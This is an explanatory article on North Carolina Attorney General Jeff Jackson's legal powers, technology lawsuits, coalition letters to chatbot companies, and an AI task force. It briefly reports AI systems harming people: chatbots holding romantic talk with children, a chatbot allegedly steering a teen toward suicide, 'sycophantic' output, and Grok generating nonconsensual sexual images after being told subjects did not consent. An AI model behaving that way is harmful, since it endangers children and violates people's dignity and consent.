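# Jeff Jackson, Attorney General of North Carolina, on chatbots, children's safety and state AI laws

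## Jackson's career and the legal powers of his office

Jeff Jackson (born 1982) is an American Democratic politician, lawyer and National Guard officer who has served as Attorney General of North Carolina since January 1, 2025. The state's voters elect the attorney general, who is its chief legal officer and can sue companies on the public's behalf. In August 2025, Jackson signed a letter warning chatbot companies about harm to children. That November, he and Derek Brown, Utah's Republican attorney general, announced an AI Task Force, a forum for attorneys general and AI companies. He has also opposed a federal moratorium that would ban the enforcement of state AI laws for a set period.

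Jackson decides whom North Carolina sues under its existing consumer protection statute, which covers nearly every kind of business, including AI companies. Only the legislature can write an AI law, but this power to sue is the main reason his views on AI carry more weight than those of most politicians.

### Soldier, prosecutor, legislator

Jackson grew up in Chapel Hill and enlisted in the Army Reserve in 2002, while studying at Emory University. The Army sent him to Kandahar Province in Afghanistan with a psychological operations unit. He earned a law degree at the University of North Carolina in 2009 and worked as a prosecutor in Gaston County, west of Charlotte, and as a business litigator at a private firm. He still serves in the military, as a major and lawyer in the North Carolina Army National Guard.

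Jackson's political career began in 2014, when a state senator from Charlotte resigned and local Democratic precinct members chose Jackson to replace him, with 25 of the 49 votes. He served in the state senate through 2022. He also ran for the US Senate but withdrew from the race in December 2021. In 2022 he won a seat in the US House of Representatives, where he sat on the Armed Services Committee and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

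He served only one term. The Republican-controlled state legislature drew a new map that put his Charlotte home in a heavily Republican district, and Jackson ran for attorney general instead. The incumbent, Democrat Josh Stein, was leaving to run for governor, a race he won. Jackson beat the Republican Dan Bishop by 51.4% to 48.6%, a margin of about 160,000 votes out of 5.6 million.

Outside North Carolina, Jackson is best known for his TikTok videos. As a congressman he posted short, calm explanations of what Congress was doing, starting with the fight over the House speakership in January 2023, and they drew a very large audience. In March 2024 he voted for the House bill that would force TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it barred from the United States. Many of his followers were furious that he had done so while still using the app to reach them. He apologized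 on TikTok for how he had handled it and said he had expected a sale, not a ban. Less than a year later, as attorney general, he was in charge of a lawsuit against TikTok.

### How the office acts against a company

The most relevant law is Chapter 75 of the North Carolina General Statutes. Section 75-1.1 prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce." A practice is deceptive if it tends to mislead people, even if the company did not intend to. The standard for unfairness is looser, and state courts consider, among other things, whether a practice offends public policy or substantially injures consumers. The wording is old and general, and it applies to apps and chatbots as readily as to other products.

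A case usually starts with an investigation. Chapter 75 lets the attorney general question a company's employees and demand its papers before suing, and the big technology cases have depended on what those papers revealed. If the evidence looks strong enough, his office files a complaint in civil court. These cases don't lead to prison sentences. A judge who finds for the state can issue an injunction, an order to stop or change a practice, and can make the company refund its customers. The judge can also impose civil penalties on companies that knowingly broke the law, which section 75-15.2 caps at $5,000 for each violation.

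A maximum of $5,000 per violation is trivial for a large technology company, so the size of the total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. In the TikTok case, the state's lawyer said more than a million children and teenagers in North Carolina had signed up. If a court counted each of them as one violation, the maximum penalty would be over $5 billion. That count is hypothetical, and a judge has discretion to set a far lower penalty, but the possibility of such a large total gives a company a reason to negotiate.

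Jackson's newsletter *Gasoline and wedding photos* (November 18, 2026) describes a suit against a wedding photography company that had cheated more than 200 couples. The state won, and the judge ordered the owners to hand over the photos they still had, repay the couples and pay civil penalties, and banned them from selling photography or video services. The case used every remedy in the chapter against a business too small to fight for long. By Jackson's count, the office has about 10,000 active cases, and most of them are more like this one than like a fight with Meta.

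Large companies can fight these cases for a long time, and many end in a settlement. The state and the company agree on terms and ask a judge to enter them as a consent judgment. A company that later breaks the terms is violating a court order.

Three technology cases show how far these powers reach. Jackson inherited all three from Stein.

### TikTok

Stein sued TikTok in October 2024, three months before he left the office. The state sued under both parts of the statute. It alleges that the two companies, TikTok and its parent ByteDance, built the app to hook minors and misled the public about how safe it was.

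No North Carolina court has yet decided whether any of that is true, because the parties are still arguing over whether the state's courts may hear the case. According to ABC11's *North Carolina Supreme Court hears arguments in TikTok lawsuit* (2026), ByteDance asked the state's Business Court to dismiss the suit for lack of jurisdiction. The lower courts refused, reasoning that the company has relationships with users in the state, and ByteDance appealed. The state Supreme Court heard the appeal on September 9, 2026, and did not rule that day.

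A state court can't judge every company whose product turns up in the state; the company must have directed its business there in some way. TikTok's lawyer argued that the app is a single nationwide service, tailored to each user and not to any state. He said a website for fans of North Carolina sports would probably be subject to the state's courts even if someone ran it from Chicago, but that TikTok is nothing like such a site. Josh Abram, arguing for the state, answered that the company had made millions of contracts with North Carolinians and that it sends their children push notifications and ads targeted by location. He said those were the company's "own choices."

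The state seems to have the stronger argument. If a company can collect data and revenue from a million young people in a state without answering to that state's courts, then the larger and more uniform a service is, the fewer courts have authority over it. A chatbot company in San Francisco that offers the same program nationwide could also make TikTok's argument, and a ruling for TikTok would give that company a precedent in North Carolina.

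Other states have got further against TikTok. Law360's *Texas Judge Finds TikTok Let Minors See Harmful Content* reports a ruling that the company broke Texas law by misleading consumers about its content moderation and how well its "restricted mode" worked. Alabama obtained a settlement of at least $100 million, along with usage limits and age verification, according to Law360's *TikTok To Pay At Least $100M, Curb Teen Use In Alabama Deal*. Claims of this type can therefore succeed, but North Carolina's has not yet been decided.

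### Meta

Of these cases, only the one against Meta has produced a result, a settlement of at least $451 million. Stein joined the case in 2023 as part of a bipartisan coalition with 41 other attorneys general (EdNC, *NC Attorney General Jackson announces $451 million minimum settlement with Meta*, 2026). The states alleged that Meta built Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to young people and misled the public about it.

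The investigation produced strong evidence against Meta. In his newsletter of September 2, 2026, *Inside the landmark Meta deal*, Jackson quoted internal documents in which people at Meta wrote that "our product exploits weaknesses in human psychology" and that "Instagram is a drug." According to EdNC, the records also showed that Meta knew its apps were disrupting children's sleep and schooling, and that millions of its users were under 13.

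Meta tried and failed to end the states' claims before trial. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes a June 2026 ruling by the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who found real factual disputes about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew of its under-13 users. In August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial in a bellwether, a test trial meant to guide the rest of the litigation. North Carolina wasn't part of it. In the trial's second week, Meta settled with all the states in the wider case. The judge suspended the trial and entered the consent judgment the same day, August 26, according to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper.

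The settlement changes the default settings for every user aged 13 to 17:

- a limit of two hours a day
- no access to feeds from midnight to 6 a.m.
- no push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays during the school year
- interruptions after every 15 minutes of scrolling, with a harder block after an hour
- no visible counts of likes, and no filters that mimic cosmetic surgery

Meta must also verify ages, with 95% certainty for users aged 13 to 15 and 90% for those aged 16 and 17, and an independent auditor will check its compliance from inside the company. The limits for teenagers are defaults that a parent can loosen. Jackson says the point of this design is that teenagers who reach a limit have to ask a parent. The effect of the limits will therefore depend on how many parents agree to loosen them, which is not yet known.

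In August and September, Jackson put North Carolina's share of the Meta settlement at between $451 million and $645 million. The minimum is 70% of the maximum because part of the payment is conditional. In IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*, a report from an association of privacy professionals, Meta said that about 30% of the national total, some $5.3 billion, depends on YouTube and TikTok each adopting a daily limit, a night mode and age checks, and each paying a matching sum. By November, Jackson was describing the settlement as worth $490 million to the state. The first payment, $41 million, had arrived, and he expected the next in January 2027. The legislature decides how to spend the money, and Jackson has asked it to fund after-school and summer programs, crisis helplines and school health staff.

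The four states at trial had been seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties, along with changes to the platforms, notes Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). The whole settlement, for about four dozen states, comes to less than a tenth of that, but no judge had shown any sign of granting the $200 billion. Jackson defends the settlement by saying that the states expected to win a lot of money in court but not the safety features, because judges find it hard to write detailed rules for software and easy to impose a fine. He has a point, although the states evidently thought platform changes were worth asking the court for. He also said, at a press conference covered in Axios' *Meta settlement gives social media its Big Tobacco moment* (2026), that continuing the litigation would have put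 any of these protections "many years away."

Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. JURIST notes that the agreement leaves enforcement to the courts and the governments that signed it. A North Carolina mother who finds Instagram working on her son's phone at 2 a.m., for example, can't sue Meta for breaking the settlement. She can complain to Jackson's office, which may or may not act. She can still sue over harm to her own child, and hundreds of school districts and individuals are pursuing such claims against Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok.

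### RealPage

The third case does not involve children, but in one respect it is the closest of the three to AI because it concerns an algorithm's output. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to apartment building owners. In August 2024, Stein joined the US Department of Justice and several other states in suing the company on North Carolina's behalf.

The state alleges that landlords who should be competing each give RealPage private data, such as the rents their tenants actually pay and how many of their units are empty. The software then allegedly uses the pooled data to recommend prices for each landlord's apartments. A landlord with empty units would normally cut the rent to fill them before a competitor does. If both take their prices from a program that uses data from both, neither has much reason to cut rents first, and rents stay high. The state alleges that landlords priced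 about a third of their one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham this way. Jackson says this affected tens of thousands of families.

This is a matter for antitrust law, which protects competition, as well as the law on deception, because tenants could be overcharged without anyone lying to them. The Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute of 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. The case would be easy if Charlotte's landlords had met and fixed the rent, but they may never have spoken to each other. The main question is whether landlords form an agreement when they give private data to the same company, knowing that their rivals are doing so too, and then follow its recommendations. RealPage argues that landlords are free to reject what the software recommends.

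RealPage asked the judge to dismiss the case, and Jackson reported in November 2026 that the judge had refused. At that stage, a judge assumes the state's allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal. So the ruling doesn't establish that RealPage raised anyone's rent, but it does mean that arguing "the software suggested it" isn't enough to get the case dismissed at this stage. This matters to any company whose program sets prices for competing businesses.

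### Where lawsuits fall short

A lawsuit of this type begins after people have been hurt. About three years passed between Stein joining the Meta case and Meta agreeing to turn off teenagers' notifications during school, and the company then had up to six months to make the changes. The TikTok suit has been less successful. It was almost two years old when the state's highest court heard argument on whether it could go ahead. AI companies release new models every few months, so a three-year case would end in a judgment about a product the company had long since replaced.

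A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. Jackson says Meta's main worry in the negotiations was that safety features would put it at a disadvantage against YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. The clause holding back 30% of the money is meant to get two of those rivals to adopt such features too. A statute could have bound all four companies on the same day, but Jackson wrote that "we did this because Congress didn't."

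An attorney general can enforce only laws that legislatures have already passed, and old statutes don't always fit new products well. In the Meta case, JURIST reports, the judge found that if the federal children's privacy law applied to Meta, the company had not met the law's requirements for notifying parents and getting their consent. The deception claims were stronger because Meta's public statements contradicted what its employees wrote. Jackson would have a much weaker case against a chatbot company that had made no promises about safety. He would have to argue that the product was unfair, and a court would have very little precedent for deciding what fairness requires of a program that talks to children.

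## What Jackson has demanded of chatbot companies

Jackson's main tool against chatbot companies has been the coalition letter, a public letter signed by many attorneys general. A company can legally ignore such a letter, but sending one takes weeks rather than the years a lawsuit takes. A letter may also help a later lawsuit. Civil penalties in North Carolina require a knowing violation, and a company that has received a written warning from 44 attorneys general will find it harder to claim ignorance.

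### The August 2025 letter

On August 25, 2025, those 44 attorneys general wrote to the chief executives of Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and several smaller companies, including the makers of Chai and Replika, companion chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or character. Jackson led the effort with Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Alan Wilson of South Carolina, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). Two of the four are Democrats and two are Republicans. Jackson signed the letter, but the wording is the group's and may differ from how he would have put it himself.

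Eleven days earlier, Reuters had reported on Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. In the letter, the signatories wrote that Meta had approved assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They also cited lawsuits involving other companies. One, against Google, alleged that a highly sexualized chatbot had steered a teenager toward suicide. Another alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had hinted to a teenager that he should kill his parents. Both cases were pending, and no court had found the claims true.

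The attorneys general then argued that companies are legally responsible for what their chatbots do to children. If it would be unlawful for a person to do something to a child, they wrote, a company can't excuse it because a machine did it. They called the companies "the most immediate line of defense" because the companies can see how children use their products. They also argued that children who use chatbots are consumers, and that companies that profit from them owe them legal duties. The signatories blamed regulators for part of the damage from social media, writing that "government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough," and promised to act faster this time.

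The point about consumers matters most in court because it brings chatbots under existing statutes like North Carolina's Chapter 75. The point about machines is weaker than it sounds, since laws against soliciting children generally punish a person who knowingly does it. A program isn't a person, so a prosecutor would have to prove what somebody at the company knew.

The letter sets no technical standard. The attorneys general wrote "Don't hurt kids" and called this "an easy bright line," but it isn't one, because an engineer still has to decide whether a chatbot may explain contraception to a 14-year-old or help her write a love story for English class, and how sure the company must be that she is 14. Unlike the letter, the Meta settlement a year later set a numerical standard for age checks.

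Jackson's own statement, published the next day in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Continues Efforts to Protect Children from Deepfake Pornography* (2025), was milder than the letter. He said that AI "can create enormous opportunities," but that companies had to do far more to keep children safe and "these platforms need to step up now." His office advised parents to check privacy settings, explain to children that people use fake sexual images for blackmail, watch for changes in a child's behavior, and report any such image of a minor to the police and the FBI. It admitted that parental controls are "limited and often difficult to use." It also told parents to warn their children about confiding in AI tools, because "anything you share online will likely always exist in some form."

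Several companies changed their products that autumn. Meta had already told Reuters that the document was genuine and that it had removed the passages on romantic talk with children. At the end of August it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September. Character.AI went furthest and barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

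It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The Reuters story had embarrassed Meta before any attorney general wrote to the company, and bereaved parents were suing both OpenAI and Character.AI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also had leverage that Jackson lacked, because they could review OpenAI's plan to restructure itself. *Too Much Chatter*, an account by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes how they met with OpenAI after the August letter and then wrote to its board, repeating the concerns about children and mentioning their power to review the plan.

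In December 2025 another coalition sent the industry a letter. Troutman Pepper Locke's *State Enforcement in the Wake of Trump Executive Order Targeting State Regulation* reports that 42 attorneys general complained of "sycophantic and delusional" output, meaning answers that single-mindedly seek the user's approval and answers that are false or likely to mislead. Unlike the August group, the signatories listed safeguards that developers should adopt.

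It is unclear whether Jackson signed the December letter. Six weeks later, his office issued a press release listing his earlier demands to AI companies, which included the August letters but not the December one. This is only weak evidence that he did not sign, because his office did not present the list as complete.

### How the theory would fare in court

Jackson could sue a company under Chapter 75 if it advertised a companion chatbot as safe for teenagers and the chatbot drew a 13-year-old in Greensboro into a sexual conversation.

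Deception would be the easier claim. The state would have to show that the company promised safety in the course of business and that the promise tended to mislead people. The company would answer that "safe" never meant perfect, and that one bad conversation among millions doesn't make an advertisement false. So the state would need evidence of a pattern, such as complaints from other families, failed internal tests, or logs of similar chats with other children. Jackson's power to demand company documents before suing would be essential, as would the letter's point that companies can see what happens on their products. Logs that someone at the company had read would also help prove the knowledge required for civil penalties.

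If the company had never promised safety, the state would have to argue that sexual conversation with a 13-year-old is unfair because it offends public policy and causes substantial injury. The public policy argument is easy, since the criminal law already forbids adults to solicit children. Proving the injury might take expert witnesses and a long trial.

The company would probably argue first that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. Character.AI made this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother's suit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She let most of the case go forward, including a claim under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair practices. The ruling helps Jackson only somewhat, because a trial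 judge in Florida doesn't bind a court in North Carolina, Conway left the question open, and the parties settled in January 2026 before an appeals court could take it up.

The state would also have arguments if a court treated the output as speech. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, so the deception claim would survive. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. The Court accepted that a state may keep children from seeing sexual material that is legal for adults. That reasoning wouldn't cover every flirtatious message, since much romantic talk is far from obscene even by the standard for minors.

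The other defence is Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for content that somebody else provides, which is why people usually can't sue Facebook over another user's post. It fits chatbots badly because the company's own model writes the replies. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, and Character.AI didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the Garcia case. A company whose users design the characters would have a better argument, since it could say that the sexual element came from the user who wrote the character. In the Meta litigation, the judge ruled in 2024 that Section 230 blocked part of the states' unfairness claims about design features, while their deception claims went ahead.

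On balance the state should win the deception case if it has the documents. The unfairness case could go either way.

Kentucky has filed a suit close to this hypothetical. It sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026, in the first suit by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Kentucky alleges that the company lacked meaningful age checks and effective filters, so that sexual material reached children. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, another law firm's summary, shows that the state also alleged that the company reused people's conversations to train its model and hid how it handled children's information. This data claim has an advantage for a prosecutor because it concerns what the company did with its records, not whether a chatbot's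 words are speech.

### Grok's sexual images

The same week as the August letter, Jackson joined 47 attorneys general in writing to search engines and payment companies about real or AI-made sexual images of identifiable people who hadn't agreed to them. The coalition wanted search engines to show warnings and steer users away, and payment companies to cut off sellers of the images or the tools for making them. This strategy assumes that the makers are obscure websites that depend on larger companies for customers and money.

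In January 2026, Jackson led a bipartisan coalition in making demands of xAI, one of the larger chatbot companies. Elon Musk's xAI owns the chatbot Grok and the social network X, and for several weeks X users could have Grok alter photographs of real people and post the results publicly. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating and* (2026) cites a New York Times count of 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 41% of which were sexualized images of women. That is at least 1.8 million sexualized images, or about 200,000 a day.

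On January 23, Jackson led 35 attorneys general, himself included, in a letter to xAI. Skrmetti and Wilson, his Republican partners from August, were not among them, though Utah's Derek Brown was. The coalition asked xAI to explain how it would:

- make Grok unable to produce nonconsensual sexual images
- remove the images that already existed
- act against the users who had made them
- let X users decide whether Grok may edit what they post

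These demands are much more concrete than "don't hurt kids," because an outsider can test whether Grok still undresses people in images and check whether a setting exists. Jackson's own comments were also harsher this time. He said, "This is about basic dignity," and called the use of Grok to harass and demean women "entirely predictable."

Earlier in January, xAI had limited image-making through Grok on X to paying subscribers, and then said it had blocked Grok there from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The attorneys general acknowledged that the number of sexualized images seemed to have fallen, but asked for assurance that the measures worked. When Reuters reporters tested Grok in the following weeks, it still made some sexualized images of people, even after the reporters told it that those people didn't consent. Neither xAI nor the coalition appears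 to have published the plan the coalition had asked for, if xAI ever sent one.

The request to remove images gained some legal force in May 2026, when the federal Take It Down Act began requiring platforms to delete nonconsensual intimate images at the victim's request, normally within 48 hours. This requirement applies only after someone has found an image and complained, and it covers only nudity and sexual acts, which leaves out many of the bikini pictures that Grok produced. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it, so Jackson can't use the act against X himself. To enforce the demand that Grok stop making the images, he would have to use Chapter 75.

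### Character.AI's chat logs

The warning that things shared online exist forever became a practical problem in October 2026, when Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. Its assets included users' private conversations, which by the states' count came from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Some users had talked about suicide or eating disorders with chatbots that posed as therapists.

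A coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the court on October 14. One of their main worries, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), was that a buyer could lift Character.AI's restrictions on minors because the company had adopted them voluntarily. Lee (2026) reported in *Attorney General Jeff Jackson raises concerns about user data as chatbot company* that Jackson was raising concerns about users' private information by October 20. In November, North Carolina, 40 other states and the District of Columbia formally objected to the sale. Nothing suggests that Jackson led this coalition.

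Bankruptcy law helped the states because it limits how a bankrupt company can sell personal information it has promised not to hand over. Either the sale must be consistent with the promise, or the court must appoint a privacy ombudsman and approve the sale after considering the facts. The states quoted Character.AI's privacy policy, which said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). The court appointed an ombudsman at the coalition's urging.

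The draft contract, however, included none of the nine conditions the states had set for any sale, according to Rijo (2026), *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. In their November objection, the attorneys general complained that the buyer could resell the data and wouldn't have to follow the old privacy policy or delete data when users asked. The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs, was formed on November 13 and chosen the next day. Character.AI disclosed only later that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it.

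Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, up from an opening offer of $10 million. In a large concession, Character.ai announced that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A week and a half earlier, the states were objecting to terms that included those accounts, so pressure from them or from the ombudsman probably led to the change.

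Adults' chat histories will move to the new owner, which the company says is committed to high privacy standards. The chats of any 13-year-old who claimed to be 19 when signing up will move too, unless Character.AI has worked out the child's real age. The judge has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8, 2026, and could still add conditions.

This is the clearest result Jackson has helped get against a chatbot company, and it took the states less than two months. They could move that fast because Character.AI needed a judge's permission to sell. OpenAI and xAI don't need such permission to keep running their chatbots.

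### Other states have sued

Jackson does not appear to have sued any chatbot maker, though he is willing to sue big companies, including technology companies. In his November 2026 round-up of cases, he described a new suit against Amazon, which he accuses of rigging its advertising auctions, and one against the discount chain Dollar General over its prices.

Other states have sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026. On October 14, Iowa sued the company, accusing it of failing to warn and restrict young users of ChatGPT, and the attorneys general of Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia joined Iowa's to announce their own suits. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana were also suing, according to Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026). Oregon followed in November with a claim for more than $2 billion, according to News From The States' *Oregon sues Open AI for more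 than $2B for child endangerment, misleading* (2026). Most of these attorneys general are Republicans, but Arizona's and Oregon's are Democrats, so party doesn't explain why Jackson is not among them.

These attorneys general are using the legal theory in the August letter, which most of them signed. Iowa's Brenna Bird is using her state's consumer fraud act, much as Jackson could use Chapter 75, so she would not need a new AI statute. She and her colleagues chose separate suits instead of a joint one so that each could rely on their own state's law. Nebraska's Mike Hilgers also wants Nebraska parents on the jury. Kris Kobach of Kansas said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 bills introduced hadn't had a committee vote.

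Jackson may have reasons to wait before suing. PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as its IPO* describes an investigation led by New York and California, and North Carolina could be taking part without having said so. The Meta case, his biggest success, also came out of a joint investigation. He also runs an AI Task Force whose members include OpenAI, and it would be awkward to sue a company while asking it to help write safeguards. But he hasn't publicly given either reason. The letter he co-led ended by promising that companies which knowingly hurt children "will answer for it," and more than a year later other signatories are trying to hold them accountable in court.

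### The chatbot bills in Raleigh

North Carolina's legislators have proposed rules that would make such a suit easier. Senate Bill 963, *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), would require any chatbot that deals substantially with health information to have a license from Jackson's department, whose staff could inspect its source code and test its answers. Developers would have to show in controlled trials that the chatbot works. Licensing chatbots would be a large new job for the department. The bill provides $50,000 to publicize the licensing rules, far less than the cost of a team that can audit AI models.

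The bill's second part would impose a "duty of loyalty" on nearly all commercial chatbots. A company could not design its chatbot in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests. It would need reasonably effective systems to respond when users say they intend to hurt themselves or others, and companion chatbots would need systems to prevent emotional dependence. In the Greensboro case, the state could rely on a duty written for chatbots instead of having to persuade a judge that an old ban on "unfair" practices covers a chatbot that flirts. It would still have to argue about what a user's best interests are, and expert witnesses would dispute what counts as "emotional dependence".

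Senator Burgin introduced the bill, and on May 4, 2026, the Senate sent it to its Rules Committee. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026) shows that Senator Batch also tried to pass the duty of loyalty by adding it, along with a ban on offering chatbot therapy to minors, to a bill on children's social media accounts. A company that broke the therapy ban would have automatically violated section 75-1.1, so Jackson could have enforced the ban with his existing powers. The Senate tabled the amendment.

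Jackson has no known public position on either proposal.

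## The task force with Utah's attorney general and AI companies

The August 2025 letter was a demand that chatbot companies not hurt children, and it left their engineers to work out what that meant. Jackson then tried to do so with the companies. On November 13, 2025, he and Utah Attorney General Derek Brown announced the AI Task Force, with OpenAI and Microsoft, two recipients of the letter, as its first partners. Brown, a former state legislator and chairman of Utah's Republican Party, had taken office the same month as Jackson.

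The chairs gave the task force three jobs, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025):

- identify new problems with AI, with help from law enforcement and outside experts
- develop "basic safeguards" that AI developers should follow, especially to protect children
- keep a standing forum in which attorneys general follow the technology and coordinate their responses

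The safeguards are the ambitious part because companies might have to change their products to follow them. The Attorney General Alliance, a nonprofit that brings attorneys general together with companies, helps run the task force.

### What each side wanted

Jackson's main argument was that Congress had failed to act. Before the launch, he told CNN that Congress had done nothing about social media or internet privacy, "not even for kids," and had come close to "handcuffing states from doing anything real" about AI (Duffy, *OpenAI and Microsoft team up with state law enforcers on AI safety*). He meant the moratorium, which he and Brown had both opposed earlier that year. He still wanted Congress to legislate, but he didn't expect it to move quickly and thought attorneys general should try to fill the gap.

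Brown made a conservative case for the task force. He said at the launch that freedom includes "being free from manipulation or exploitation by powerful technologies," and that he wanted to stop abuses of AI "before they ever happen." He also had a state law to protect. Troutman Pepper Locke's *North Carolina and Utah AGs Launch AI Task Force* (2025) lists four states with recent laws on AI governance, including Utah but not North Carolina. Twelve days after the launch, Brown helped lead a letter to Congress opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) describes the letter.

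OpenAI and Microsoft spoke more generally and promised no particular safeguard. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that attorneys general had a key role in making sure AI "earns people's trust." Kia Floyd, who runs Microsoft's state government affairs, hoped to "promote innovation and consumer protection." Both companies also have a practical interest that they didn't mention, because one set of safeguards that many states accept is easier to follow than fifty different sets, and a company that helps write the safeguards can argue against the expensive ones.

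### How voluntary safeguards could become binding

As Duffy noted, any safeguards the task force develops will be voluntary. No legislature created it, so it can't demand documents, sue a company or issue binding rules. The attorneys general in it can still investigate and sue under their own states' laws. Jackson told CNN that this power made the task force different from "a group of think tanks coming together," because attorneys general who track AI together may find it easier to take joint legal action.

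A voluntary safeguard could also become legally enforceable if a company promised to follow it. Suppose the task force decided that chatbots shouldn't hold romantic conversations with anyone under 18, and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would comply. If ChatGPT kept having those conversations, Jackson could sue OpenAI for deception. Texas has already used its general consumer law against Pieces Technology, a health care company it accused of overstating the accuracy of its generative AI product. They settled in late 2024, and Troutman Pepper Locke calls this the first settlement involving generative AI under a state consumer protection act.

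Customers could also pressure developers to follow the safeguards. *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises companies that buy AI tools to check whether their contracts fit the safeguards as they emerge. A school district choosing a tutoring chatbot could do the same and refuse to buy from a developer that wouldn't agree to the safeguards.

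None of this would affect a company that makes no promises and has no cautious customers. Character.AI and xAI, whose chatbots have drawn some of the most serious complaints, are not among the task force's announced partners.

OpenAI and Microsoft, the two companies that joined, disagreed about what counts as safe. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's protections for children would let it allow erotic conversations for verified adults. Soon afterward Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, told CNN that his company wouldn't allow sexual or romantic conversations even for adults. A safeguard that both companies would accept would probably cover only minors. At OpenAI, it would work only as well as the company could tell a 16-year-old from an adult. The task force would therefore have to decide how accurate age checks must be, and OpenAI has far better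 data on their accuracy than any attorney general.

### One meeting and no published safeguards

The task force first met on January 14, 2026. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), which gave the fullest public account, Jackson called AI "the issue of our time" and discussed medical advances, deepfakes and robocalls. Brown said that attorneys general can often act faster than legislatures and may sometimes have to sue. Tania Maestas, the alliance's general counsel, led a discussion in which states raised child safety, deepfake pornography, privacy and security, along with AI's potential benefits for workers and businesses.

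Answering reporters' questions afterwards, the chairs said their priorities were deepfake pornography, chatbots' effects on children, and large technology companies' accountability for harmful content. They also said they were seriously concerned about fake videos of election candidates. Several of these topics were already in the letters of August 2025. Orrick mentions plans for further meetings, but no draft safeguard, timetable or commitment from a company.

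Nine days after the meeting, Jackson and Brown were among the four attorneys general who led the letter to xAI about Grok's sexual images, according to *AG Chronicles* (2026). So the two offices could agree quickly on specific demands, though they did so in a coalition letter to a company outside the task force.

As of early December 2026, more than a year after its launch, the task force has published no safeguards. Jackson and Brown expected more companies and states to join, but they don't appear to have announced a new company partner or a second meeting. The Attorney General Alliance's *AI Task Force* page lists the chairs and the three aims but no companies, meetings or results. The task force hasn't formally ended. *A.G. Jackson Urges Congress To Establish Federal AI Regulations* (Eastwood, 2026) still described Jackson as its co-leader in September 2026, when he joined 25 other attorneys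 general in asking Congress for federal AI safety rules. The members may be meeting and drafting safeguards in private, but until they publish them, developers can't follow them and parents can't hold anyone to them.

Other attorneys general have coordinated without any visible help from the task force. Eight of them sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026 and made the same core allegation, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Jackson had told CNN that the task force might make joint legal action easier. The eight suits are close to that kind of action, but neither North Carolina nor Utah filed one.

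In November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit in her own office to enforce the state's AI laws, investigate harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). She will have a state AI safety law to enforce from January 2027. Jackson has no comparable law, so the task force would be more useful to him than to her if it produced voluntary safeguards.

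### The alliance and its sponsors

The Attorney General Alliance began in 1982 as the Conference of Western Attorneys General, which dealt with regional issues such as water rights and public land. It now has members across the country and hosts conferences, webinars and working groups on subjects from cannabis to cybercrime. It had hosted many conversations about AI before the task force, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*.

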